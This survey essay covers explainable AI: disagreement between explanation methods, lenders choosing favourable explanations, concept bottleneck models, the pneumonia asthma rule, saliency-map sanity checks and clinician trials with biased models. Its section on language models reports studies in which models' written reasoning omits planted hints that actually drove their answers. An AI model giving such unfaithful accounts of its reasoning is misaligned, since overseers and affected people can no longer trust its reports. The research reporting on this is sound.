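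More recent studies suggest that much of this still holds. Kareem, Willemsen and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?*, interviewed 15 engineers and product managers at nine news organisations, including the BBC and Der Spiegel, about the software that recommends articles. No organisation reported using explanation algorithms, though one interviewee thought colleagues probably did. Three organisations had built internal dashboards to show editors what the system was doing. Several interviewees doubted that readers wanted explanations, and one said only one person, a student, had asked about the system in its first year. This is weak evidence of what readers want, because the study by Schmude and colleagues showed that people do not always think to ask.

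News recommendations matter less to the individual than loans or diagnoses, so there is less pressure to explain them. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of research on company practice, reports that developers increasingly adapt LIME and SHAP to show the features most relevant to their stakeholders, where they once used the standard output. None of these recent studies repeats Bhatt and colleagues' comparison across industries, so they cannot show how far the balance has shifted. Even when developers adapt an explanation to its readers, they usually still decide what is relevant to those readers.

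### When methods disagree

Developers often run several explanation methods on the same prediction and get conflicting results, which Krishna and colleagues named the disagreement problem. Of the 25 data scientists they interviewed, 22 almost always used more than one method, and 21 often got conflicting explanations. Twenty-four considered the numerical values from different methods incomparable. They looked instead at which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each raised or lowered the score.

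Krishna and colleagues turned these habits into six measures. Suppose two methods explain why a model rates a defendant as likely to reoffend, and rank five features by importance, with a sign for the direction of the effect:

- Method A: prior offences (+), age (−), time in jail (+), type of charge (+), sex (+)
- Method B: prior offences (+), age (+), sex (+), time in jail (+), type of charge (+)

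The first four measures compare only the top features, here the top four. The last two compare the order of all five.

| Measure | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Features in both top fours | 3 of 4 |
| Rank agreement | Those also in the same position | 2 of 4 |
| Sign agreement | Those in both top fours with the same sign | 2 of 4 |
| Signed rank agreement | Those with the same position and sign | 1 of 4 |
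| Rank correlation | Similarity of the two orders, from −1 to 1 | 0.7 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Pairs of features in the same order | 8 of 10 |

A developer could report that these explanations agree on 80% of pairs or on 25% of the top features. The two methods give opposite answers to a defendant who wants to know whether his age counted against him.

Krishna and colleagues applied six explanation methods to models for four datasets, and the rate at which the methods disagreed varied widely. For a neural network trained on COMPAS, a set of American criminal-justice records with seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods produced feature rankings that were negatively correlated for some defendants. Agreement on the top five features was higher, but it could not have fallen below 60%, because any two sets of five features out of seven share at least three. Disagreement was greater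 for German credit data, with 20 features, and greater still for a model that sorted news texts by topic, where most pairs of methods agreed on the position of fewer than a tenth of the top eleven words. For images, the correlation was 0.90 between LIME and a version of SHAP, but 0.001 between two methods based on gradients (how quickly the output changes with small changes to each input).

Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 25 participants, 13 from universities and 12 from companies, to find out how people choose between them. Participants chose the version of SHAP 67% of the time it was offered, and one of the gradient methods 7% of the time. In about a third of cases they preferred a method for its theory or because it was newer, without referring to the explanation itself. In another third they chose the explanation that better matched their intuition,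 which tests whether it is plausible rather than faithful. In 23% they said LIME and SHAP were the right methods for tabular data.

The paper reports that 86% of practitioners either use arbitrary rules of thumb or do not know how to resolve disagreements. That figure is based on the 14 participants who said they met the problem in their own work, of whom seven had personal rules, five had no method, and two measured faithfulness. The group is too small to establish how common these habits are, but the later survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues found a similar pattern, with ease and popularity outweighing research.

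*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a way to reduce disagreement between explanation methods by training models so that the developer can set how much the methods disagree. This lets a company avoid giving conflicting reasons, but two methods can agree and both leave out what the reader needs to know. If Sarpong and Commey are right that different methods answer different questions, the developer still has to decide which question to answer.

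### When the explainer and the reader have opposed interests

An engineer who picks a poor explanation method for her own use has good reason to replace it. Bordt and colleagues call this a cooperative context, in which everyone wants the most useful explanation. They contrast it with an adversarial context, such as a bank explaining a refusal to a customer who may use the explanation to challenge the decision. The bank has a reason to prefer an explanation that is hard to challenge.

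Their argument depends on how much choice the bank has. A complex model has no single true reason for a decision, only various summaries of its behaviour. The bank chooses the model, the explanation method, the method's settings and the baseline, and each choice can change the explanation. In the German credit data, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person. Many of the options are technically respectable, so a judge or regulator has no objective ground for calling the bank's choice wrong. The bank can therefore pick the explanation that suits it without saying anything false. Companies can also make explanations deliberately misleading.

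They think an outside examiner would not solve the problem. To check that an explanation fits a decision, she must at least be able to submit cases to the model and see the results. But with that access, she can test the model for discrimination directly and ignore the bank's explanations.

The experiments behind this argument show that a bank could choose in its own favour, not that any bank has done so. The bank's and the applicant's interests are also only partly opposed, since a bank gains from learning that it lost a good customer to a clerical error. Explanations are redundant only for an examiner with access to the model. The applicant has no such access and would know even less without an explanation. A regulator could remove much of the bank's freedom by prescribing a method and a baseline, although its choice might be as arbitrary as the bank's. The bank would still choose the model,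 but it could no longer pick a different method or baseline for each case.

### What one explanation can rule out

Even a well-meaning bank may give an applicant an explanation that lets her conclude nothing reliable about how the model treats other cases. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, prove this for several popular methods on tabular data. They start with F, the set of all models the applicant considers possible. Once she knows the decision about her own case, x₀, she can rule out every model that would have decided differently, which leaves the set F_predict. The explanation lets her also rule out models that would have produced a different explanation, which leaves F_explain.

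An explanation is informative if this second step limits what the model might do in other cases. Formally, if S is a random sample of other cases, there must be some chance that the models in F_explain allow fewer combinations of predictions for S than those in F_predict:

Pr(F_explain|S ⊊ F_predict|S) > 0

This requirement differs from faithfulness. An explanation that only repeats the decision is perfectly faithful but uninformative, because it rules nothing out.

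Most of the methods fail the requirement when F includes models of unlimited complexity. If the explanation is a gradient and the applicant knows only that the model's score has no jumps or kinks, one can bend any model consistent with the decision in a tiny region around her case until it has the reported gradient, without changing its predictions for anyone in the sample. The gradient therefore rules out no pattern of predictions that was possible before. SHAP values depend on a wider range of cases, but a similar argument works for decision trees, which sort cases through a series of yes-or-no questions. A tree with no limit on its questions can isolate each person in the sample so narrowly that its predictions for them don't affect the SHAP values.

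An ordinary counterfactual establishes the model's decision at only one other point. If the lender in the loan example used a model of this kind, the applicant could not infer that 53,000 euros would be enough just because 52,500 would be. Collecting more explanations doesn't help, because the negative results hold for any finite number of them.

Two kinds of additional knowledge make explanations informative. One is a limit on the model's complexity. If the gradient cannot change abruptly, its value at the applicant's case also restricts the model's behaviour nearby. A tree with at most K levels of questions can give at most 2^K different answers, so it cannot match the explanation and still fit every pattern of predictions elsewhere. The other is a stronger explanation. If the lender guarantees that a counterfactual is the closest case with a different decision, the applicant learns that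 anyone closer to her would have received the same decision she did, however complex the model is. In practice, counterfactual software searches for a close case without guaranteeing that it is the closest.

The result is stricter than everyday reasoning because it concerns what the applicant can rule out with certainty, whereas she may be content to know what is likely. It also doesn't measure how much she learns from an explanation, so one that counts as informative may still be of little use. No real model is infinitely complex, either. But the developer knows how deep the trees are or how smooth the model is, and the applicant usually does not, so how far she can rely on the explanation depends on whether the developer tells her.

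### Building a simpler model instead

Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that developers should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining complex ones. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (Leonelli, 2026) summarises her objections that post-hoc explanations are unstable, often unfaithful and no guarantee of accountability. With an interpretable model, an examiner can check the reasons against the model itself.

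This removes some of the developer's choices but not all. In the loan example, the main reason still differed for each baseline even though the scoring rule was printed. Bordt and colleagues expect interpretable models to leave less room for manipulation, but they knew of no study that had tested this where the parties' interests are opposed. Günther and colleagues show that a simple structure may not be enough. In an additive model, each input contributes separately to the score, and SHAP recovers those contributions exactly. But if the contributions can be arbitrarily complicated, one person's SHAP values are still uninformative. Publishing the whole model would remove the guesswork, but post-hoc methods appeal to companies partly because companies can use them without disclosing the model.

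Developers are also limited by what they can build. Moshkovitz and colleagues, who include Rudin, prefer interpretable models where feasible, but accept that nobody knows how to build an interpretable equivalent of many modern systems. Leonelli makes the same point about language models, which no one can replace with a decision tree.

### Language models that write their own reasons

A language model can give reasons for its answers in ordinary language, without a separate explanation method, but the company that trains the model strongly influences those reasons. It selects the texts from which the model learns how people justify things. It then trains the model on sample answers and on ratings of the model's own answers, following guidelines that it has usually written itself. Raters can judge whether a reason is clear and sensible, but they cannot see the computation that led to the answer,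 so they may reward plausible reasons whether or not they are faithful. Many recent models also write a chain of thought, a series of steps before the answer. Developers often train these models by rewarding correct final answers, regardless of whether the written steps led to those answers.

Researchers test such reasons by adding something to a question that changes the model's answer and checking whether the model mentions it. In one test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave models sample questions whose correct answer was always A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, and wrote arguments for it that almost never mentioned the pattern. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops Claude, added hints about the answer to questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet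 used a hint, it acknowledged this in its chain of thought 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time. Further training on correct answers raised the rate at first, but it levelled off below 30%.

These models date from early 2025 or before, and the rates may differ for newer ones. The tests cover only influences that the researchers planted, so they do not show how often a model's reasons are unfaithful in ordinary use. They do show that a fluent explanation written before the answer can leave out what determined the answer. Moshkovitz and colleagues class chains of thought with post-hoc explanations, and on this evidence readers should check both in the same way. That is harder for a benefit claimant than for the developer, who can rerun the model with altered questions.

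Leonelli proposes taking the decision away from the language model. In a system for deciding on benefits, the language model would extract facts such as income and residency from an application. A Bayesian network, a diagram of variables linked by explicit probabilities, would then do the reasoning. Domain experts, legal authorities or auditors would specify the network, so the developer would no longer choose which factors may count. Leonelli regards translating ordinary language into the network's variables as an unsolved problem. A language model would still turn the network's result into the text the claimant reads, so someone would have to check that text against the network.

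## How domain knowledge shapes what an explanation says

Leonelli's proposal for benefit claims would let domain experts specify which factors count. Experts have less authority in most systems, but they still influence explanations by naming what a model has to recognise, restricting what it can learn, correcting what it has learned, and telling designers which findings are worth showing. In each case, someone has also decided which experts to ask.

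### Concepts that experts name

An explanation that scores how much each pixel of an x-ray contributed to a prediction is little use to a radiologist, who thinks in terms of bone spurs and narrowed joints. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) therefore splits the model into two parts. The first part, g, takes the image x and estimates a list of concepts c that people have named in advance. The second part, f, predicts the outcome y from those estimates alone, so the prediction is f(g(x)). To train both parts, developers need images that people have labelled with the concepts as well as the outcome.

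Koh and colleagues tried this on about 36,000 knee x-rays. Radiologists had rated ten concepts, such as bone spurs and the narrowing of the joint space, and graded the severity of arthritis, which the researchers put on a scale from 0 to 3. The better versions of the model had a typical error of 0.42 grades, against 0.44 for a standard network, so using the radiologists' vocabulary did not reduce accuracy. The concept models were less accurate than the standard network at recognising 200 bird species from 112 attributes such as wing colour. They got between 20% and 24% of the photographs wrong, against 17.5% for the standard network.

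A radiologist can change the estimated concepts as well as read them. If she sees that a supposed bone spur is only a flaw in the image, she corrects that value and f recalculates the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing the model's estimates with the recorded ratings. Correcting two concepts reduced the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. No radiologist took part, and a real one might misjudge a concept or spend her time on one that hardly matters. The researchers had worked out beforehand which concepts to correct first, and *Measuring What Matters* (2026) notes that the value of such corrections depends on which concepts and cases people have to check.

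Correcting a value in the model does not show what would help the patient. In an example from Koh and colleagues, swelling is a good sign of arthritis but does not cause it. Entering the right value for swelling can improve the prediction, but reducing the swelling would not cure the disease.

### What the list leaves out

Knee x-rays suit this method unusually well, because radiologists use the same concepts to assign the grade. In general, a list of concepts is complete only if the image holds no further information about the outcome once the concepts are known:

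p(y | c) = p(y | c, x)

According to *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), this condition typically fails in practice. A developer can then accept a less accurate model or let other information through, for example by adding a side channel that connects the image directly to the outcome. But the side channel may also carry information about the supposed bone spur, in which case correcting the spur's value no longer removes its whole effect.

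Information can also get through the concepts themselves, which researchers call leakage. Suppose the list omits metal implants, which help predict the outcome. The first part of the model might put the probability of a bone spur at 0.91 when there is an implant and 0.90 when there is none, and the second part might learn to use the difference. The radiologist would see a bone spur in both cases. If she corrected the value to 1, she would erase the hidden signal and could make the prediction worse.

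The developer influences how closely the model's concepts match those of the experts. One way to train the concept and outcome predictors together is to minimise the error on the outcome plus λ times the error on the concepts, where λ is a number the developer picks. When Koh and colleagues set λ to 0.01 for the knee x-rays, replacing the model's concept estimates with the correct values slightly increased its error on the outcome. The concepts still had the radiologists' names but no longer matched what radiologists meant by them.

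*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a test for leakage. The tester shuffles the concept labels among the training images and retrains the model. The labels now carry no information about the images, so a model that still predicts well must be using something else.

Researchers disagree about whether to prevent leakage. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) argues that real concept lists are nearly always incomplete, and that a model restricted to them cannot be accurate enough to be useful. *There Was Never a Bottleneck* stresses that leakage makes a model harder to interpret and correct. Both positions can be true, so the developer has to choose between accuracy and an explanation that covers everything the model used. A radiologist cannot tell from the list of concepts which of these the developer chose, so she also needs the result of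 a leakage test.

A complete list of concepts can still leave out what matters to the patient. She may care most about pain or whether she can climb stairs, which nobody can read off an x-ray. Choosing the radiologists' grade as the outcome had excluded concerns like these before anyone listed a concept.

### Rules about direction and ranges

Experts can also restrict what a model learns from the data. A credit officer might require that an extra late payment never raise an applicant's score if everything else stays the same:

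score(late payments + 1, rest) ≤ score(late payments, rest)

The simple loan rule obeys this monotonic constraint because it deducts 5 points for each late payment, but a complex model may not. Suppose a lender used to approve people with three late payments only if they had a guarantor, and did not record the guarantors. These borrowers would have repaid unusually well, so a model trained on the records could learn that a third late payment is a good sign. An attribution might then show that payment as a point in an applicant's favour. Common software for building models from decision trees lets the developer enforce the constraint with a single setting.

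The constraint carries over to the explanation. If the applicant has more late payments than the baseline, replacing the baseline value with hers in the Shapley calculation cannot raise her score, so that factor's share cannot be positive.

The applicant will therefore never read that paying late helped her, but the model may still be wrong. The constraint fixes the direction of an effect but not its size, and it does not restore the guarantors missing from the records. It covers only the input it is applied to. If the model has a separate input for months since the last late payment, a new late payment changes both inputs, and the score could still rise unless the lender constrains the second input too.

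Someone also has to know whether an input should raise or lower the prediction. Hardly anyone would object to a rule that more late payments never raise a credit score. A rule that more years at an address never lower the score would build the lender's idea of stability into the model, whereas a tenants' adviser might want to remove that input altogether. Some effects have no single direction, since very low and very high heart rates are both dangerous.

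Another restriction is to divide a measurement into ranges. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a pneumonia project in which medical experts divided age into ten bands and split other measurements into bands too. Caruana and colleagues later compared a model that used these bands with one that used exact values. The model with exact values had an AUC of 0.86, meaning an 86% chance of rating a random patient who died as riskier than a random survivor. Using the bands lowered the AUC by about 0.01.

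The bands also limited what the model could show. With exact ages, the estimated risk jumped at about 67 and again at about 86. Both jumps fall inside an expert band (64 to 68 and 84 to 88), but a banded model can place a jump only at the edge of a band. Caruana and colleagues suggest the first may be related to retirement. The second may be chance, or doctors may have treated patients over 85 differently, which those patients would want to know.

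### The asthma rule

Constraints help when experts know in advance where the data will mislead. Otherwise they have to look at what the model has learned. A project begun in the mid-1990s aimed to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models. A less accurate program learned rules that people could read, and one of them was that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia.

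According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the researchers asked the doctors about the pattern at their next meeting. The doctors considered asthma a serious danger but thought the pattern was probably real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner.

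The data could not show this, because the 46 items recorded for each patient cover medical history, examination, laboratory tests and chest x-rays, but not the treatment that followed. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20% of patients with asthma would die under ordinary care and 8% die in intensive care, while 11% of all pneumonia patients die. The records contain only the 8% and the 11%, so a model that fits them well will treat asthma as protective. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would withhold the intensive care that lowered the death rate to 8%. More records of the same kind would not help, and no hospital could ethically send asthmatic patients home to discover the 20%. The doctors could explain the pattern because they knew how hospitals treated such patients.

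The neural networks had almost certainly learned the same thing, and the researchers knew ways to correct it. They rejected the networks because they could not tell what else was wrong. The networks might, for instance, have made a similar mistake about pregnant women, who might also have received especially intensive treatment. The project went ahead with logistic regression, which gives each factor a single weight that an expert can change by hand.

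Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a newer kind of interpretable model on records of 14,199 patients. The model adds up values from separate graphs, one for each factor and one for each of a few pairs of factors. The asthma pattern reappeared, and chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk, perhaps for the same reason. An expert can repair the model by deleting the asthma graph or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk.

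Neither repair is derived from the data. After a deletion, the explanation omits asthma, although the doctors think it matters a great deal. If the expert redraws the graph instead, she has to decide how much asthma matters. Adding 1 to the risk score multiplies the odds of death by about 2.7, and adding 0.5 multiplies them by about 1.65. Whichever she picks, the explanation will show her judgement alongside effects estimated from thousands of patients, and readers will not be able to tell them apart unless someone labels her change.

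Doctors may also miss errors that match their expectations and reject findings that are true but new. *Explainable AI in hospital clinical decision support systems* (Van Dort, Engelsma and colleagues, 2026) reviews 16 studies of hospital staff. In one, a participant wondered whether an unfamiliar biomarker in an explanation was "utter nonsense" or something clinicians had not known about. Developers in that study used explanations to discover new knowledge, while clinicians used them to confirm what they knew. Large models are even harder to review. For a model of hospital readmissions with almost 4,000 inputs, Caruana and colleagues discussed only three patients and the six most important factors for each.

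Finance has similar puzzles. *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (2026) reconstructs a practitioner's credit model that used app logins and cash-machine use. In that model, having a personal loan but no credit card unexpectedly counted against applicants. Someone who knows why people have a loan but no card might be able to say whether to keep that factor in the model.

### What clinicians want to see

Even when a model is sound, experts may find much of the information it uses irrelevant to their work. For *What Clinicians Want*, Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues (2019) interviewed ten intensive-care and emergency clinicians at a children's hospital in Toronto. The intensive-care clinicians had to imagine an alarm warning them of an impending cardiac arrest they had not suspected.

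The clinicians wanted to know which factors had led to a prediction, how certain it was and what information the model lacked. In intensive care, they also wanted to know which changes in the patient had triggered the prediction. They saw explanations largely as a way to justify their decisions to patients and colleagues. Seeing similar past patients might help with a diagnosis, but in intensive care there was no time to study them or to consider counterfactuals. Tonekaboni and colleagues advise against highlighting age, even if it is important to the model, when clinicians would act the same way whatever the patient's age.

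That advice makes sense at the bedside, but it changes what the explanation is for. A list without age shows the doctor what to attend to, but it no longer shows what the model relied on. In a hospital for adults, a relative who suspects that older patients get lower priority would need to see age on the list, even though the doctor finds it useless.

The ten clinicians were all residents or had finished residency, so apparently none were nurses. Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units for *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, and showed them a prototype that predicts when patients will deteriorate. Participants wanted trends in breathing or blood pressure, but saw little point in being told about a long hospital stay, since everyone knows that it raises the risk. One nurse wanted the system to name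 a likely cause, such as sepsis, instead of reporting a temperature or heart rate. Nine of the 14 asked for information beyond physiological measurements, such as earlier illnesses. For children, the suggestions included the parents' concerns.

Some of these requests are about presentation, but others require a different model. If nobody records what parents say, no explanation method can show that it mattered. The interviews were about an existing prototype, and asking nurses and parents before choosing its inputs would have given them more influence.

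Hospital staff in several studies that Van Dort and colleagues reviewed wanted to see factors they could change. One participant saw no use in a history of hypertension, because nobody can change it. But most of the models were not designed to show what to change. A list of only treatable factors looks very much like a treatment plan, yet a factor can predict a bad outcome without causing it, as swelling does in the arthritis example.

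Another common request is for professional language. Participants in several of the reviewed studies found SHAP plots hard to read, and one said, "I am not a mathematician". *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025), which includes a mock-up of a wound-care assistant, recommends basing explanations on professional reasoning instead of how the algorithm works. One of its design principles is to prioritise plausibility grounded in the field. With a language model, this could favour a convincing clinical rationale over a faithful one.

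### Air traffic controllers and "relevant" aircraft

Experts can choose the form of an explanation and still dispute what appears in it. Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, studied two programs that issue instructions to aircraft in simulations. After discussions with British controllers, they decided to show what the program planned to do and which other aircraft were "relevant" to a given one, meaning those that limited its safe and efficient route. Controllers then commented aloud as they watched the programs work.

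Hawk, the simpler program, marks an aircraft as relevant if that aircraft and another risk breaking the required separation of 5 nautical miles or 1,000 feet. The controllers rejected one of its choices because the faster aircraft was catching up at only 12 knots, or one nautical mile every five minutes. The category of relevant aircraft came from the controllers' own practice, but the developers wrote the rule for what belonged in it.

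The mismatch was useful here because the display used a category the controllers knew, so they could see that Hawk was too cautious. The other program, Falcon, plans for many aircraft together, and its display showed complete plans. One controller saw advantages in both displays but called Falcon's "a lot to interpret". These findings are preliminary and come from experts who could compare each explanation with the traffic on the screen. A loan applicant who reads "insufficient stability" has no similar way to check the lender's definition.

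### Whose categories

Consulting experts also requires choosing which ones, because they want different things from an explanation. In *Hierarchical Causal Abduction* (2026), control engineers, a mathematician and psychologists rated explanations of automatic control systems, for example in greenhouses. Specialists in control theory valued mathematical derivations, while practitioners wanted to know what to do and how quickly. In medicine, *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* suggests that an endoscopist may need to see where a lesion is, a pathologist may need evidence from the tissue, and a patient needs to know whether the result changes her options.

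Colleagues in one company can differ as well. Habiba, Mauser and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating RE Practices for Explainability*, asked eight practitioners at Daimler Truck to write and check requirements for explaining a truck's side-collision assistant. The practitioners had no shared idea of what an explanation was, and interpreted it differently depending on their background and role. When they checked the requirements, they often discussed the wording instead of whether an explanation would help anyone. Habiba and colleagues note that no legal experts took part. The group also had no truck drivers, since all eight were engineers or researchers.

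People outside the chosen profession might describe the same situation in different terms. According to *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026), some child-welfare tools have used a family's cooperativeness with caseworkers to predict the risk of maltreatment. "Low cooperativeness" could faithfully explain a high score, but it is the caseworker's description of a dispute with the parent. *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0* (2026) describes a system that monitors fatigue in industrial workers, where SHAP identified chest movement and maximum heart rate as the main predictors. The paper observes that such attributions rarely help people on the factory floor to act.

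The table compares the categories in four of these systems with alternatives. The nurse's alternative comes from the interviews by Rahman and colleagues, and the others are conjectures.

| System | What the explanation names | What someone else might name |
|---|---|---|
| Knee x-ray grading | Bone spurs, joint space | Patient: pain, trouble with stairs |
| Intensive-care alerts | Heart rate, temperature | Nurse: possible sepsis |
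| Child-welfare scores | Low cooperativeness | Parent: a disputed report, appointments during working hours |
| Fatigue monitoring | Chest movement, heart rate | Worker: a missed break, the speed of the line |

The choice of words also affects who seems responsible. An explanation that cites heart rate places the problem in the worker's body, while one that cites the speed of the line points to something the employer can change. Both may be true, but the speed of the line can appear in the model's explanation only if someone decided to measure it.

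Designers sometimes ask professionals to speak for the affected people they work with. *Humans in the Contestability Loop* (2026) used participatory design with social counsellors to develop an interface for questioning and contesting decisions in welfare fraud detection. Counsellors know the system and see many cases, but their view may differ from a claimant's. In surveys of more than 3,200 people in the US and UK, reported in the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025), people who did not receive benefits overestimated how much recipients trusted AI, even when rewarded for guessing accurately. The surveys concerned trust, not explanations, and counsellors may well guess better than the general public, but designers cannot find out whether they do without also asking claimants.

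## Whether an expert's approval shows that an explanation is good

Designers who build an explanation with experts often ask experts to judge it too. A doctor who approves of an explanation may mean that its reasons make medical sense (plausibility), that it correctly reports what the model did (faithfulness), or that it helps her decide. Researchers test plausibility by asking experts to rate the explanation or by comparing it with the experts' own reasons. They test faithfulness by changing the model or its inputs and checking whether the explanation responds as it should. They test whether an explanation improves decisions by comparing people who see the AI's advice with an explanation to people who see only the advice. That comparison has to include wrong advice, because an explanation that makes people follow every recommendation will look helpful as long as the recommendations are right.

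### Heatmaps of a model that has learned nothing

The usual explanation of an image classifier's output is a heatmap, which colours each part of the image by its importance to that output. Researchers had often chosen heatmap methods for their visual appeal. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested whether the heatmaps depend on what the model has learned.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" describes two tests of heatmaps that are meant to explain image-recognition networks. The first replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer after another, starting from the output, until nothing the network learned is left. A heatmap that describes what the network has learned should change greatly along the way. The second test shuffles the labels of the training images and trains a new network until it has memorised more than 95% of the false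 labels. Such a network can only guess the label of a new image. The paper points out that if heatmaps of CT scans stay the same after the diagnoses are assigned at random, they never explained how a scan relates to its diagnosis.

Guided backpropagation traces the output back through the network and drops negative contributions. It failed the test because it produced almost the same picture however the weights were changed, and a method that builds on it failed for the same reason. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM, which works from the network's last image-processing layer, passed. The pictures from guided backpropagation looked much like those from an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without a trained model. People can find an outline of a bird convincing as an explanation for the answer "bird" even when the network can no longer recognise birds.

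Some methods gave mixed results. One of them multiplies each pixel's value by its gradient:

share of a pixel = pixel value × gradient

A black pixel has the value 0, so its share is 0 whatever the network has learned. In an image of a white digit on a black background, only the digit's pixels can have nonzero shares. When the weights were randomized, the signs of the shares changed and their ranking soon bore no relation to the original. But a heatmap that showed only the size of each share still showed the digit, and an analyst could have mistaken it for a genuine explanation.

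Later work was less critical of guided backpropagation. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) tested it on images that contained both a shape and a digit, with one network trained to name the shape and another to name the digit. Guided backpropagation highlighted the right object for each network, and its maps looked different from those of a random network. The paper keeps the principle that an explanation must depend on the model. Passing a sanity check shows only that the explanation meets this requirement, so a heatmap that passes can still be wrong.

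An expert could not have found any of this by looking at one heatmap. Comparing heatmaps with experts' own markings tests only whether the two pick out the same areas. Harvard Medical School's *Research suggests that compared with human clinicians, image heat maps underperform* describes a 2022 comparison of seven heatmap methods with human experts, who were better at locating the signs of ten conditions on chest x-rays. When a heatmap misses the diseased area, it may be misrepresenting a good model, or it may be correctly showing that the model relied on the wrong area. A developer cannot tell from the comparison alone whether to fix the heatmap method or the model.

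### Accuracy, confidence and trust

In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (2023), Gaube, Suresh and colleagues asked radiologists and other physicians to diagnose patients from a chest x-ray, a short description and a piece of advice. They presented the advice as coming from either an AI or an experienced radiologist. Some x-rays had an annotation showing where the condition was visible. Their analysis covers 222 physicians and six cases.

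Annotations improved the performance of the non-specialists, who were physicians in internal and emergency medicine, by 5.7%. Radiologists improved by 3.4%, which could be due to chance. These results do not establish that annotations help non-specialists more, because a significant result in one group and a non-significant result in the other do not show that the groups differ. The non-specialists also rated annotated advice 0.24 points higher on a seven-point scale, but annotations made little difference to either group's confidence.

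All the advice was correct, so anyone who followed it more closely scored better. The experiment shows that annotations can help people accept good advice, but it did not test whether they help people reject bad advice. The annotations marked where a condition could be seen, not how a particular model had found it. Physicians therefore made better decisions using explanations that did not describe any model's reasoning, much as Jacovi and Goldberg had warned could happen.

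Explanations in the experts' own vocabulary might do more. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) had 14 dermatologists label 3,611 images of melanomas and harmless moles with features from an agreed list, such as grey patterns or black dots near the edge. The researchers trained a system to find these features, mark them on the image and diagnose melanoma if it found at least two. They also scrambled the pixels most important to the system's diagnosis, measured how much its score changed, and concluded that the explanations were faithful.

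In the main study, 116 clinicians diagnosed images first alone, then with the system's diagnosis, and then with its explanation too. Their balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates for melanomas and for moles) was 66.2% alone, 72.3% with the diagnosis and 73.2% with the explanation added. The last increase was not statistically significant, but the explanations raised clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses by about 12% and their trust in the system's by about 18%. Clinicians also agreed with the system slightly more often after seeing its explanations. When the system was wrong, their agreement rose from 63% to 67.9%, although that increase could be due to chance.

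Explanations helped more in a follow-up study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*. In it, 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 images while researchers tracked their eye movements, and explanations raised balanced accuracy by 2.8 percentage points over the AI's diagnosis alone. Explanations of this kind may well help a little, though less than the 6 points that the AI's diagnosis alone added in the earlier study. Confidence and trust are poor guides to that benefit, since both rose clearly in a study where accuracy barely changed.

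Experts can also misjudge their own understanding. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, review a study of 27 ophthalmologists who often overestimated how well they understood an AI's outputs. Clinicians may be less sceptical in practice than they say they are. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites earlier work by Gaube and colleagues in which clinicians who expressed doubts about AI advice relied on it anyway.

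### When the advice is wrong

The best-known trial that included wrong AI advice is by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues, published in the medical journal JAMA in 2023. In it, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants judged what had caused patients' acute respiratory failure, using case descriptions that included a chest x-ray. They first worked without AI and were right 73% of the time. They then saw six cases with a model's predictions, three from a standard model and three from a deliberately biased one. About half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw heatmaps.

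| Change in accuracy, in percentage points | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a biased model that gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. Its heatmaps highlighted bones, whose density reveals age, and ignored the lungs. Clinicians could see this evidence of the fault on the screen, but it did little to help. Heatmaps reduced the loss in accuracy caused by the biased models by about 2 points, with a margin of error from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. They may therefore have a useful benefit, but even a 7.2-point improvement would leave a good part of the loss.

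Heatmaps may be a poor way to reveal this fault. A reader cannot tell from a highlighted collarbone that the model has estimated the patient's age and treats age as a sign of pneumonia. A sentence stating this might have worked better, but the trial did not test one. The participants were not radiologists, who might have recognised the problem sooner, though later evidence gives little reason to think so. Ud Din and colleagues cite an experiment with 92 radiologists and 2,760 decisions, in which heatmaps did not reduce reliance on wrong suggestions, with or without numerical details. They also cite an eye-tracking study in which physicians paid no more attention to explanations when the AI's advice was unsafe.

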